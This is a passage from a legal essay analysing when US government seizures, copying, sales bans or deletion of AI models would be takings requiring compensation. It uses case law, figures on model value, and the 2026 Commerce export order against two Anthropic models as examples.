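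Some older seizure statutes never lapsed. The most important is section 3816 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which dates from the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the President order articles or materials whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill the order, he can take possession of its plant, mine or other facility and operate it. The government must pay fair and just compensation, including rent for the facility.

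This statute fits a factory better than an AI developer. It covers articles and materials, whereas online access to a model is a service. The government might argue that a copy of the weights is an article, but it would then have to show that Congress had authorised the military to buy one. The power to seize a developer's facilities might also achieve little, because many developers keep their weights on servers rented from cloud companies.

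Other statutes apply mainly in war or when war threatens. One lets the President take over plants that can make weapons and other military supplies. Another, in the Communications Act of 1934, lets him take control of communications networks and requires compensation. Neither mentions software or models. If no statute applies, the steel-mill ruling in *Youngstown* would probably prevent a President from seizing weights, even if he offered to pay. Congress could pass a new statute, as it did for TikTok.

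### Copying the weights while the developer keeps selling

If Congress did authorise officials to demand the weights, a court would have to decide whether such a demand is a taking of property. The government might keep its copy secret and use it only for military planning, while the developer continued selling access to everyone else. Unlike the Hornes, who lost their raisins, the developer would then lose only the power to refuse the government.

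The developer's best precedent may be *Nixon v. United States* (1992). After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, Congress ordered the government to keep his presidential documents and tape recordings. Nixon could consult them, but the D.C. Circuit held that keeping them was a per se taking because he had lost the right to decide who else could see them and what would happen to them. The government settled the case in 2000 for $18 million.

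A Texas case about a photograph favours the government. The University of Houston put Jim Olive's aerial picture of Houston on its website without permission. In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that the copying was not a per se taking, because Olive could still use the picture, license it and enforce his copyright against others.

A secret model falls between Olive's picture and Nixon's papers. The government would leave the original with the developer, as the university did with Olive. But Olive sold copies to the public, while the developer of a closed model shares the weights with no one, much as Nixon wanted to control access to his papers. If a judge thinks a trade secret protects only an advantage over competitors, as parts of *Monsanto* suggest, the government takes very little by keeping a confidential copy, but it takes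 a good deal if the judge thinks a trade secret protects the owner's right to decide who has the information.

The developer would also have a respectable argument under the *Penn Central* test. Its financial loss might be small, but it had no reason to expect the demand if no such law existed when it trained the model. The Court noted in *Penn Central* that courts have often found takings where the government acquires resources for a uniquely public function. Acquiring a model to run for the army fits that description more clearly than regulating how a company sells it.

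### Orders that pay the market price

A compulsory order can be a taking even if the government pays for the goods. During the First World War the Navy issued a compulsory order for tobacco to Liggett & Myers. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that the Navy had taken the tobacco by eminent domain, so the government owed the company interest for paying late. But if the government pays the full market price on time, the owner has little left to claim.

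A developer's customers may still lose money. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steel mill's whole output for the year. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. If a DPA order used up a developer's computing capacity, a hospital that lost its access would probably go uncompensated too. The hospital might not be able to sue the developer either, because the DPA protects companies from liability for complying with an order.

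That protection does not require the government to reimburse every later cost. Hercules and another chemical company made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War under contracts backed by the DPA. Veterans sued the manufacturers, which contributed to a $180 million settlement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the two companies could not recover their share from the government on the theory that it had implicitly promised to cover such losses. A developer forced to supply a model for weapons should therefore ask for an express promise to cover later claims.

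Anthropic's case also shows why compensation may not resolve a developer's objection. The company was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon but objected to two uses, including surveillance. Even if it proved an unrestricted licence was worth more than a restricted one, the Court of Federal Claims could award it only the difference in price, and the surveillance could continue. Such a company would do better to challenge the order's legality. Rozenshtein expects the company would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

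### What the weights are worth

Just compensation is based on the owner's loss, so the amount does not increase if a seized model saves the army the cost of a thousand analysts. A court values the model as of the date of the taking. Training costs are only indirect evidence of its market price, because a model that cost $500 million to train last year may be worth much less after a rival releases a better one.

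Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1940s and 1950s suggest limits on what the government would have to pay for a model. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a steam tug after its own wartime needs had driven up the price of tugs. The Court held that it did not have to pay for the increase it had caused. By the same reasoning, a developer could not charge more because the Pentagon urgently needed its model.

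*United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) concerned 760,000 pounds of black pepper that the government had taken. The owner wanted 22 cents a pound, arguing that it could have kept the pepper until wartime price controls ended. The Court held that the legal maximum of 6.63 cents was enough. If a law already restricted the sale of a dangerous model, the government would similarly argue that it owed only what buyers could legally pay.

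Lost profits are harder to recover. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land where a family grew a special grade of corn for canning. It paid for the land but not for the canning business that the family had to abandon. Expected earnings can still affect the award, because a buyer would consider them when deciding how much to pay for a model. But the developer usually cannot recover both the model's price and the profits already reflected in it.

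Invented figures make the difference clearer. A developer expects its model to earn $400 million this year after costs, $300 million next year and $200 million in the year after that, when newer models will replace it. Ignoring interest and risk, the rights to the model are worth $900 million. The government could affect those earnings in different ways:

- **It keeps a confidential copy for a year.** No customers leave. If a bank would pay $60 million to run the model on its own computers for a year, that fee is good evidence of what the government owes. If the developer has never sold such licences, experts would have to estimate a price, and the government might argue that the developer lost nothing.
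- **It takes exclusive use for a year.** The developer has to stop serving everyone else and loses $400 million in earnings. When it gets the model back, many customers have moved to rivals, and it earns only $180 million and $120 million in the remaining two years. That is another $200 million lost. *Kimball Laundry* would let it seek some of this second amount as well, up to what a temporary operator would have paid for control of its customer base.
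- **It publishes the weights.** Anyone can now run the model, but the developer still earns $180 million over the three years by hosting it for customers who want technical support. It has lost $720 million.

*Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) gives some support to the argument that a confidential copy costs the developer nothing. Washington State had taken the interest on small sums that lawyers held for their clients. The Supreme Court decided, five to four, that the state owed the clients nothing because their money would have earned no net interest without the state's programme. A developer that could have sold the government a licence has a stronger claim to compensation, because it lost the fee.

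The publication figure is less certain than it looks. If a rival was about to release an equally good model for free, a buyer would have paid much less than $900 million even before the government acted. The developer might also claim that publication helped competitors build their next models, but it would have to show which further secrets they learned from the weights. It could not simply claim a share of everything they later earned.

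### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On request, developers would have to provide material that could include code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

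The bill would also have the department prepare options for Congress on how to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One listed option is "potential nationalization". To take over a company, Congress would have to pass another law and either pay the owners or leave them to sue under the Tucker Act.

The takings risk in the testing programme depends on what the Department of Energy does with the weights after a test. The department also runs national laboratories that do weapons research. If it kept a model and used it for that work, the developer could argue that testing had become commandeering. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting how each copy is used and setting a date for deleting it.

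### Senator Sanders and half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government acquire 50 per cent of the stock of the major AI companies through what he calls a one-time tax. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who defends strong property rights, calls the plan unconstitutional in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that shares are private property, so taking half of them is a taking, just as seizing half a house would be. In his view, calling the seizure a tax doesn't change this, because a government could otherwise take a house and call it a tax payable in land. Somin also stresses that Sanders wants the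 government to gain control of the companies, which an ordinary tax does not give it.

The best reply relies on Congress's power to tax. Courts almost never treat a tax as a taking, even when it is ruinous. In *Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of 15 cents a pound on margarine and other butter substitutes, although the seller said the tax destroyed the business. Congress could impose a tax equal to half of each company's value and let the company pay in cash or newly issued shares. Congress would then be demanding money, with shares as one way to pay.

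A tax of that kind would face a different constitutional obstacle, because direct taxes other than income taxes must be divided among the states by population. That is hardly workable for a tax on a few companies whose owners live mostly in a few places. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on companies' undistributed foreign earnings but expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth. Sanders's supporters could argue that his is a tax on doing business as a corporation, like the one the Court upheld in 1911, but that tax was based on a company's income, not its total value.

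Somin has the better argument about the plan he describes, because it would take specific property and the control that goes with it. The tax version is easier to defend, but a company with enough cash could pay the tax and keep all its shares, leaving the government with no control. Congress could also buy the shares. Half of a company worth $400 billion would cost about $200 billion at the market price.

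Sanders's complaint about unpaid writers and artists is relevant to that price, because a buyer would offer less for a company facing large copyright claims. The government would therefore owe its shareholders less. Somin points out that the writers would receive nothing from the seizure and would still have to sue.

### The Intel deal

The federal government had already acquired part of a technology company without passing a law to seize it. In August 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would own about 10 per cent of the chip manufacturer Intel. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) gives the terms as 433.3 million non-voting shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. The government paid by converting grants and pledges Intel was receiving under existing programmes.

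In that article, the lawyer Cathy Gellis argues that the deal was a taking because the government paid with money it already owed Intel, got the shares too cheaply and improperly pressured the company. The discount was worth about $1.9 billion on the day of the deal. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

Her argument is weaker than it first appears. The government paid about $8.9 billion for the shares, at $20.47 each, which is roughly the part of the $11.1 billion in grants and pledges that Intel had not yet received. Much of that money depended on Intel meeting construction and production targets, and the deal relaxed many of those conditions. Investors who buy large blocks of new shares also often get a discount. Most importantly, Intel agreed to the deal, and a company that sells its property normally has no takings claim. To overcome that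 consent, Intel would have to prove that the government coerced it unlawfully, which is much harder than showing that it had little choice.

Shareholders who object to such a deal may be unable to sue over it themselves. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80 per cent of the company in return. A trial judge later held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the old shareholders nothing because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit rejected the shareholders' claim because their loss came from the dilution of their shares, which meant that the claim belonged to AIG, and AIG had decided not to sue.

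AI companies may face similar negotiations, since Somin reports that the Trump administration has considered acquiring stakes in major developers. He thinks such deals are also open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than outright seizure. A developer that signs under pressure will find it hard to claim later that the government took its shares. One that refuses and then loses government business may have to argue retaliation, as Anthropic did.

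## 2026: orders that keep a model off the market

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting foreign nationals use its two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Nobody appears to have claimed that the order was a taking, so no judge has decided what the government owes a developer whose model it keeps off the market. Judges have decided similar questions about building bans and quarantined livestock, and most of the property owners lost.

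### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. It was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. An Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reported it to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

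In a June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The restriction would last "until further notice". Lutnick gave no reason for it and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

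The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

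On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, regained access, according to Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The department lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

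Lutnick's power to impose them is doubtful. He used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely without receiving a copy is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, neither the Act nor the regulations establish that access is an export.

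### A customer's suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard, Legion said losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because it could not later regain the competitive position it was losing.

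Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and an emergency-powers statute. It also argued that the order violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists those claims but no takings claim. Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

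The court never ruled on the order's legality. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit once access returned.

Legion had good reasons to challenge the order's legality rather than seek compensation. It needed the model back, and the Court of Federal Claims could have awarded it only money. A federal statute also generally prevents that court from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. But Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judge might have considered only whether Lutnick had acted wholly outside his powers or violated the Constitution. A takings claim does not depend on that kind of review. It would also have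 survived the end of the controls, because the owner would be seeking payment for a loss it had already suffered.

### Why the customer has less to claim

Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Blackmun noted in *Monsanto* that contracts can count as property, although their status as property is still disputed. In February 2026, *Brief of Prof. Richard A. Epstein and the Manhattan Institute* (Epstein, 2026) supported a petition asking the Supreme Court to decide whether a contractual right is property under the Takings Clause.

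Even a clear yes would probably not have helped Legion. The order was directed at Anthropic, and Legion lost access as a result, much as the steel buyer in *Omnia* lost its cheap plate when the government requisitioned the mill's output. The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to sanctions in *Chang v. United States* (1988). American engineers lost well-paid jobs in Libya when President Reagan banned Americans from working there. The court found no taking because the government had not taken over their contracts, only made it unlawful to carry them out.

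Legion's loss would also have been hard to measure. It had used Fable 5 for three days, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Legion could claim at most the difference between working with Fable 5 and with the next best model. Its contract may also have let Anthropic withdraw a model.

Anthropic's position was stronger. It owned the weights as a trade secret and the order restricted its use of them, so it could have claimed for its own loss without relying on someone else's. The government could still have tried to blame the company for part of the damage, since the order left Anthropic free to serve Americans. That argument is weak for the first few days, when Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality and faced criminal penalties for a mistake. It would become stronger after several months, because by then a developer could have built a system for checking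 nationality.

### What a banned model is still good for

A developer in Anthropic's position would find few direct precedents for a takings claim. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, notes that owners have challenged American export bans on software and technology on free speech and due process grounds, and that courts have said little about takings. The developer would have to argue from cases about other kinds of property.

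A developer's takings claim would probably fail under the total-wipeout rule, because the developer could usually still use the banned model internally, for example to generate training data for its next one. It could also reuse the training methods, and it might be able to sell a version without the dangerous capabilities. TikTok's claim failed because the company also had options left.

For the first two weeks, the June order restricted even internal use, because Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence. Its American employees did not, so some use remained. After June 26, the company also had paying customers for Mythos 5.

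If officials ban general sales of a model but let the army, the intelligence agencies and a few defence contractors keep using it, the developer could argue that the government has reserved the model for itself, which looks more like commandeering than a ban. This argument is persuasive if agencies decide who may buy and then use the lack of other buyers to force down the price. It is much weaker if they pay the ordinary price for access the developer was already offering them.

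### One model, one right or the whole company

*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) is the leading case on what property a judge should compare the loss to. It concerned two neighbouring lots on the St. Croix River. The Murrs' parents bought the lots separately in the 1960s and built a cabin on one. Local rules later prohibited owners of adjoining small lots from selling or developing them separately. The Murrs wanted to sell the empty lot to pay for work on the cabin.

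The Supreme Court treated the Murrs' two lots as one property and found no taking, by five votes to three. Together, the lots were worth $698,300 under the rules and $771,000 without them, a loss of about 9 per cent. The loss was far larger for the empty lot alone. An appraiser valued it at $40,000 if nobody could build on it, and the other valuations in the case implied that it would have been worth almost ten times that if building were allowed. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that the lots were worth more together than separately, because the empty one gave the cabin privacy and more room. Chief Justice Roberts would have followed state-law boundaries, since a flexible test lets the government benefit from whichever definition makes the loss look smallest.

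A developer challenging a ban would want the property defined as narrowly as possible, for example as the right to release the model to the public, because the ban destroys that right completely. But this definition conflicts with the eagle-feather case, in which the right to sell was only one of the rights that make up ownership. It would also make every prohibition count as a total loss.

The government would prefer to count the whole company as the property. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, so even a loss of $900 million would have been about a tenth of one per cent. This definition is too broad. The Court combined the Murrs' two adjacent lots but did not add in everything else the family owned.

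A judge following Kennedy's approach would probably treat the model and its close variants as a single piece of property. Developers name, price and sell models separately, and Lutnick's letter identified the models it restricted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count together because one was a version of the other. Older models might matter too, since some customers who lost Fable 5 would have paid for another Claude model, reducing Anthropic's loss.

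### When the ban is temporary

In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it later withdraws it. The church ran a camp in a canyon, and after a flood destroyed the buildings in 1978, the county temporarily banned construction there. The Supreme Court rejected the California courts' view that the church could have the ban overturned but could not recover money for the time it had been in force.

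The church still received nothing. The Supreme Court had assumed, without deciding, that the ban was a taking, and a California court later found that it was not, because the ban protected people from another flood and left the church some use of the land. *First English* helps an owner that has already proved a taking, but it does not make a taking easier to prove.

The Supreme Court made it harder to win a total-wipeout claim over a temporary ban in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan to keep the lake clear. Landowners argued that the total-wipeout rule applied because they had lost all use of their land during that time. By six votes to three, the Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that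 a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land's value recovers when the ban ends. He left owners free to rely on the *Penn Central* test and suggested that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He argued that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the land for those years and left it empty, and he saw no difference for the owner. His comparison has some force, but a majority had already rejected similar reasoning in *Central Eureka*, where gold mines stayed closed for almost three years without payment.

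Stevens's reasoning depends on the slow pace at which land is developed. The trial judge in *Tahoe-Sierra* had found that owners there typically waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so a 32-month delay did many of them little harm. An AI model loses its advantage much faster. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, has changed hands about every seven weeks. A six-month ban would therefore span three or four changes of leader, and the 18 days in June lasted more than a third as long as a typical lead.

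Those figures somewhat exaggerate the commercial damage, since customers keep paying for good models that are no longer the best. But a developer could reasonably argue in court that a temporary ban can cause a permanent loss, because a model that would have been the best available may face cheaper and better competitors by the time the ban ends.

The developer would also have to show that the ban was more than an ordinary regulatory delay. The Federal Circuit requires extraordinary delay to treat a slow permit decision as a taking. In *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004), oil companies waited 45 months while the government studied whether drilling near a nuclear waste site was safe, and the court denied them compensation. The oil was still there afterwards, which again distinguishes it from a model. Even so, a court would almost certainly find 18 days too short.

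### A six-month ban in figures

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $4 billion before newer models replace it. The government bans its release for six months because testers have found a jailbreak. Competitors launch similar models in the meantime, and the developer now expects only $2.5 billion. It has lost $1.5 billion, or 37.5 per cent of its expected revenue.

A court would be more interested in what the model was worth to a buyer, which depends on its earnings. Suppose running and selling the model would cost $2 billion without the ban and $1.4 billion with it, because the developer would need fewer computers but still have to pay some staff and rent. Expected earnings would then fall from $2 billion to $1.1 billion, a loss of 45 per cent. If the judge instead measured the loss against the developer's whole family of models, worth $20 billion, the same $900 million would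 be only 4.5 per cent.

Owners have lost far more without compensation. Hadacheck's land may have fallen in value by over 90 per cent. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld zoning rules that the owner said had cut the value of land near Cleveland from $10,000 an acre to $2,500, a loss of 75 per cent.

The most awkward precedent for this developer is *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011). Congress had prevented the owner of an apartment complex from paying off a federally insured mortgage early, which kept the rents low for several years. The Federal Circuit compared the lost income with the value of the whole property over its remaining life, not just the years of restriction, and found a loss of 18 per cent. The judges added that they knew of no court that had found a taking where the value fell by less than half.

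That makes a claim based on a loss of 37.5 or 45 per cent unpromising, though it is not a fixed threshold. The developer would need an unusually strong case on the other two factors. Its best way to show a larger loss is to prove that the delay ruined the launch. If big customers signed three-year contracts with competitors during the ban, expected earnings might fall to $500 million, a loss of 75 per cent.

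### Permanent bans, deletion and late rules

A permanent ban gives the developer a much better case. If the developer can use the model only internally and for a few approved customers, and these uses are worth $150 million, the model has lost 92.5 per cent of its expected earnings. The total-wipeout rule still does not apply, but losses of this size have sometimes led to compensation under *Penn Central*. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal quarantine against bird flu stopped a family from using its turkeys for breeding, so the family had to sell them for slaughter. The Federal Circuit upheld an award for a loss of 77 per cent.

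An order to delete the weights goes further because it also ends the developer's internal uses. Unlike the feather dealers, who still possessed their property, the developer has nothing left of these particular weights. Its loss might still be smaller than under a permanent ban. If it has kept the data and the training code and may lawfully train the model again for $300 million, it loses that amount plus its earnings in the meantime. It would not have this option if the order also banned retraining.

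Courts disagree about whether the government must pay for goods it orders destroyed but does not want for itself. Most bump-stock owners who brought takings claims over the federal ban lost, but in *Lane v. United States* a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to dismiss an owner's claim. A similar question arose when police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while pursuing an armed fugitive, causing about $50,000 of damage. A federal appeals court held that the Takings Clause did not cover destruction necessary to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the issue was important and unresolved.

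The same exception might cover an order to delete an AI model that was attacking hospital computers, much as *Caltex* excused destruction in an emergency. The exception would be harder to apply to a model stored securely on the developer's own machines.

American regulators have already required companies to delete models, though as a remedy for misconduct. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had allegedly misled customers about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with users' pictures, and because it agreed, the case offers little guidance on compensation. A company that broke the law to get its training data would also struggle to argue that it reasonably expected to keep the model.

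Timing affects claims against all these orders, as it does claims against disclosure laws. A developer that trained its model before anyone proposed a ban has the stronger claim. Anthropic could have cited Commerce's three advisory opinions on remote access and President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days after that order.

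The government would reply that the Export Control Reform Act dates from 2018, so Anthropic trained both models knowing that officials could restrict emerging technology. It could also cite *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004). In that case, a company spent about $40 million fitting out a large fishing ship and obtained the necessary permits, which Congress then cancelled with a rule that affected only that ship. The Federal Circuit reversed the company's award of about $37 million because the government already controlled fishing in those waters and owning a ship did not include a right to fish there.

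The comparison helps the government less than it first appears to, because fishing in federal waters had required permission for years, while American companies had been free to sell software to most foreign customers. But a developer that begins training after June 2026 can no longer say that an export order against a model is unforeseeable. Its expectations would be weaker, though it would not automatically lose its claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that an owner who acquires property after a restriction takes effect may still challenge it.

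A developer that voluntarily delays a release has an even weaker claim. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the administration's request. To claim compensation for that delay, OpenAI would have to show that the request was really an order.

### When the developer's own tests show the danger

A developer's best argument is that the government singled out one company, without a published standard, to protect everyone from cyberattacks, and that the delay destroyed much of the value of a short-lived product. If the public is safer as a result, the argument goes, it should share the cost. The argument is strongest where competitors keep selling models with the same abilities, as Anthropic said they did in June, because the banned developer then bears the whole burden and the public gets little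 extra protection.

The government's best defense is that it owes no compensation for stopping a dangerous use, and it may be able to prove the danger from the developer's own documents. Anthropic had described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as too dangerous for public release. When it launched Fable 5, it warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a method that defeats most of a model's safeguards. A government lawyer could also use these statements to show that the company should have expected officials to act on the danger.

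Two farming cases show how much this evidence can matter. The family in *Yancey* had healthy turkeys and won compensation. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the government barred a farm from selling fresh eggs from hen houses that had tested positive for salmonella, though the farm could still sell them for pasteurising at a lower price. The Federal Circuit denied compensation, partly because the loss was modest and partly because the rules protected people from food poisoning. A model that fails its developer's safety tests is like the eggs from those hen houses, and sales to approved customers are like the farm's lower-priced sales for pasteurising.

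How much the tests help the government, however, depends on the danger they show. Suppose a developer finds that its model, without safeguards, can break into hospital networks that no earlier model could enter, and that a jailbreak can remove those safeguards in ten minutes. A court would very probably let the government ban the model without compensating the developer until the problem was fixed. If the tests show only that the model can find simple software flaws, as cheaper models on sale already do, they are better evidence for the developer. Anthropic also had favourable results to cite. It said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

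Judges may not examine such evidence closely when officials invoke national security, as they did against TikTok. In a takings case in the Court of Federal Claims, the government would at least have to explain the danger if it wanted to use it as a defence, though it might ask to do so in secret.

The defence also weakens once the danger has passed. Brandeis observed in *Mahon* that Pennsylvania would have to lift its mining restriction if the risk disappeared. If a developer repairs the jailbreak in the third week of a six-month ban and independent testers confirm the repair, the government needs another reason to continue the ban for the remaining five months. If it has none, the developer could seek compensation for those months alone, but the smaller loss would make a taking harder to prove.

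## Whether the prospect of paying deters regulators

Officials who expect to pay an AI developer compensation for a ban or disclosure rule may weaken, delay or drop it, even if the developer would probably lose in court. Scholars disagree about how often this happens and whether the public benefits when it does.

### Arguments for making government pay

The main economic argument for compensation is that a government that can take property without paying will take too much of it. Economists call this fiscal illusion: officials ignore costs that do not appear in their budget. *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* lists it as one of three standard justifications, along with fairness to the owner and the need to win over powerful owners who would otherwise block useful projects.

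Suppose a ban costs a developer $900 million and prevents cyberattacks that would cost the public $500 million. An agency that pays nothing may impose the ban even though it does more harm than good, but it might reconsider if it had to pay the developer $900 million.

However, the agency does not collect the benefits of its rules either. If the same ban prevented $2 billion of damage, it would be worth having, but the agency would still owe $900 million and receive none of the $2 billion. A duty to pay can therefore discourage good rules as well as bad ones.

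A deeper objection is that officials respond to votes more than budgets. Factory owners who must pay for their pollution will reduce it when that costs less than paying, because they keep the savings, but the head of an agency keeps none of the money the Treasury saves by avoiding a judgment. Few voters would notice an award of $900 million, which comes to less than $3 for each American. Many might reward a politician for banning a model they feared. Defenders of government liability answer that money spent on judgments cannot go to programmes that win votes. That is plausible for a small city but much less so for the federal government.

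If regulators respond more to politics than to budgets, compensation could even make regulation easier. AI developers are few and rich, and each has a lot to lose from a ban, so they have good reason to lobby against it. The millions of people it would protect each have much less reason to lobby for it. Paying the developers might soften their opposition. *The Hidden Function* proposes another purpose for compensation, which is to stop politicians from profiting personally from takings.

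### Arguments against full compensation

The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro argued in 1984 that full compensation can make owners careless. An owner who knows that the government will probably need a piece of land for a road should hesitate to put an expensive building there, but has no reason to hesitate if the government will pay for the building. In 1986 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow extended the argument to legal changes generally, describing compensation as a kind of free insurance against new rules. *Uncompensated Takings* calls this case against compensation a staple of economic writing on the subject, and notes that the argument's supporters would rather have owners buy private insurance.

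For AI, the problem concerns safeguards as much as spending. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and will earn $1.5 billion if it stays on sale. There is a 50 per cent chance that the government will justifiably ban it as soon as it is finished, but the developer could reduce that chance to 10 per cent by spending another $50 million on safeguards.

Without compensation, the developer should build the safeguards, because it can then expect to earn $1.35 billion and spend $1.05 billion, for a profit of $300 million. If it skips them, it can expect to lose $250 million. With full compensation, it gets $1.5 billion whether or not the government bans the model, so building the safeguards would only reduce its profit by $50 million.

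This argument assumes that officials ban the right models. If they arbitrarily ban harmless ones, refusing compensation will discourage developers from building things people need. Private insurance might not help much, since an insurer would know far less than the developer about how dangerous the model was. American law already avoids part of the problem, because the harm-prevention defence makes the owners of the most dangerous models unlikely to be paid.

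Heller and Krier, in *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings*, suggest treating whether the government should pay when it regulates as a separate question from whether each owner should be compensated. Sometimes there are good reasons to make the government pay but not to compensate each owner. If it banned a model, for example, the government could pay into a public fund. It would then bear the cost of the ban, while the developer would still have a reason to build safeguards. The Constitution doesn't offer this option, because it requires the government to compensate the person whose property it has taken.

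### The budget that pays

The way the federal government pays takings awards weakens any deterrent effect. Congress set up the Judgment Fund in 1956 as a permanent appropriation for court judgments and settlements against the United States. The fund has no annual limit, and agencies generally have to repay it only in a few kinds of case, such as contract disputes. If Anthropic had won a takings award over the June order, the money would not have come from the Commerce Department's budget.

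Officials may still care about such a claim. They would have to answer lawyers' questions, hand over documents and perhaps explain a large award to Congress. A 1988 executive order also requires federal agencies to estimate the takings risk of proposed rules, including the possible cost. But the award itself poses little threat to an agency's budget.

An award for a leading AI model would still be unusually large for a federal takings case. Owen (2022), in *The Realities of Takings Litigation*, traced 472 takings cases filed against the United States between 2000 and 2014, in which owners received a total of about $453 million in 2020 dollars. A single award of $900 million would be about twice that, so Congress might take notice even if the agency did not.

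States cannot draw on the federal fund, and in federal court they are more likely to face an injunction than an award of compensation. A state that loses cannot keep enforcing its law unless it provides a way to compensate the developer, and it may also have to pay the developer's legal fees. Legislators who care more about votes than money might find an injunction worse than having to pay compensation, because they lose the policy they promised.

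Small governments may worry most about having to pay. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are averse to risk, so the prospect of one large judgment may deter them too much, and he proposes reducing what they owe. A town of 20,000 people could struggle to pay an award that would be a tiny share of the federal budget. Few towns are likely to regulate the release of AI models, though, so his argument applies more to the land cases that supply most of the evidence.

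### How often owners win

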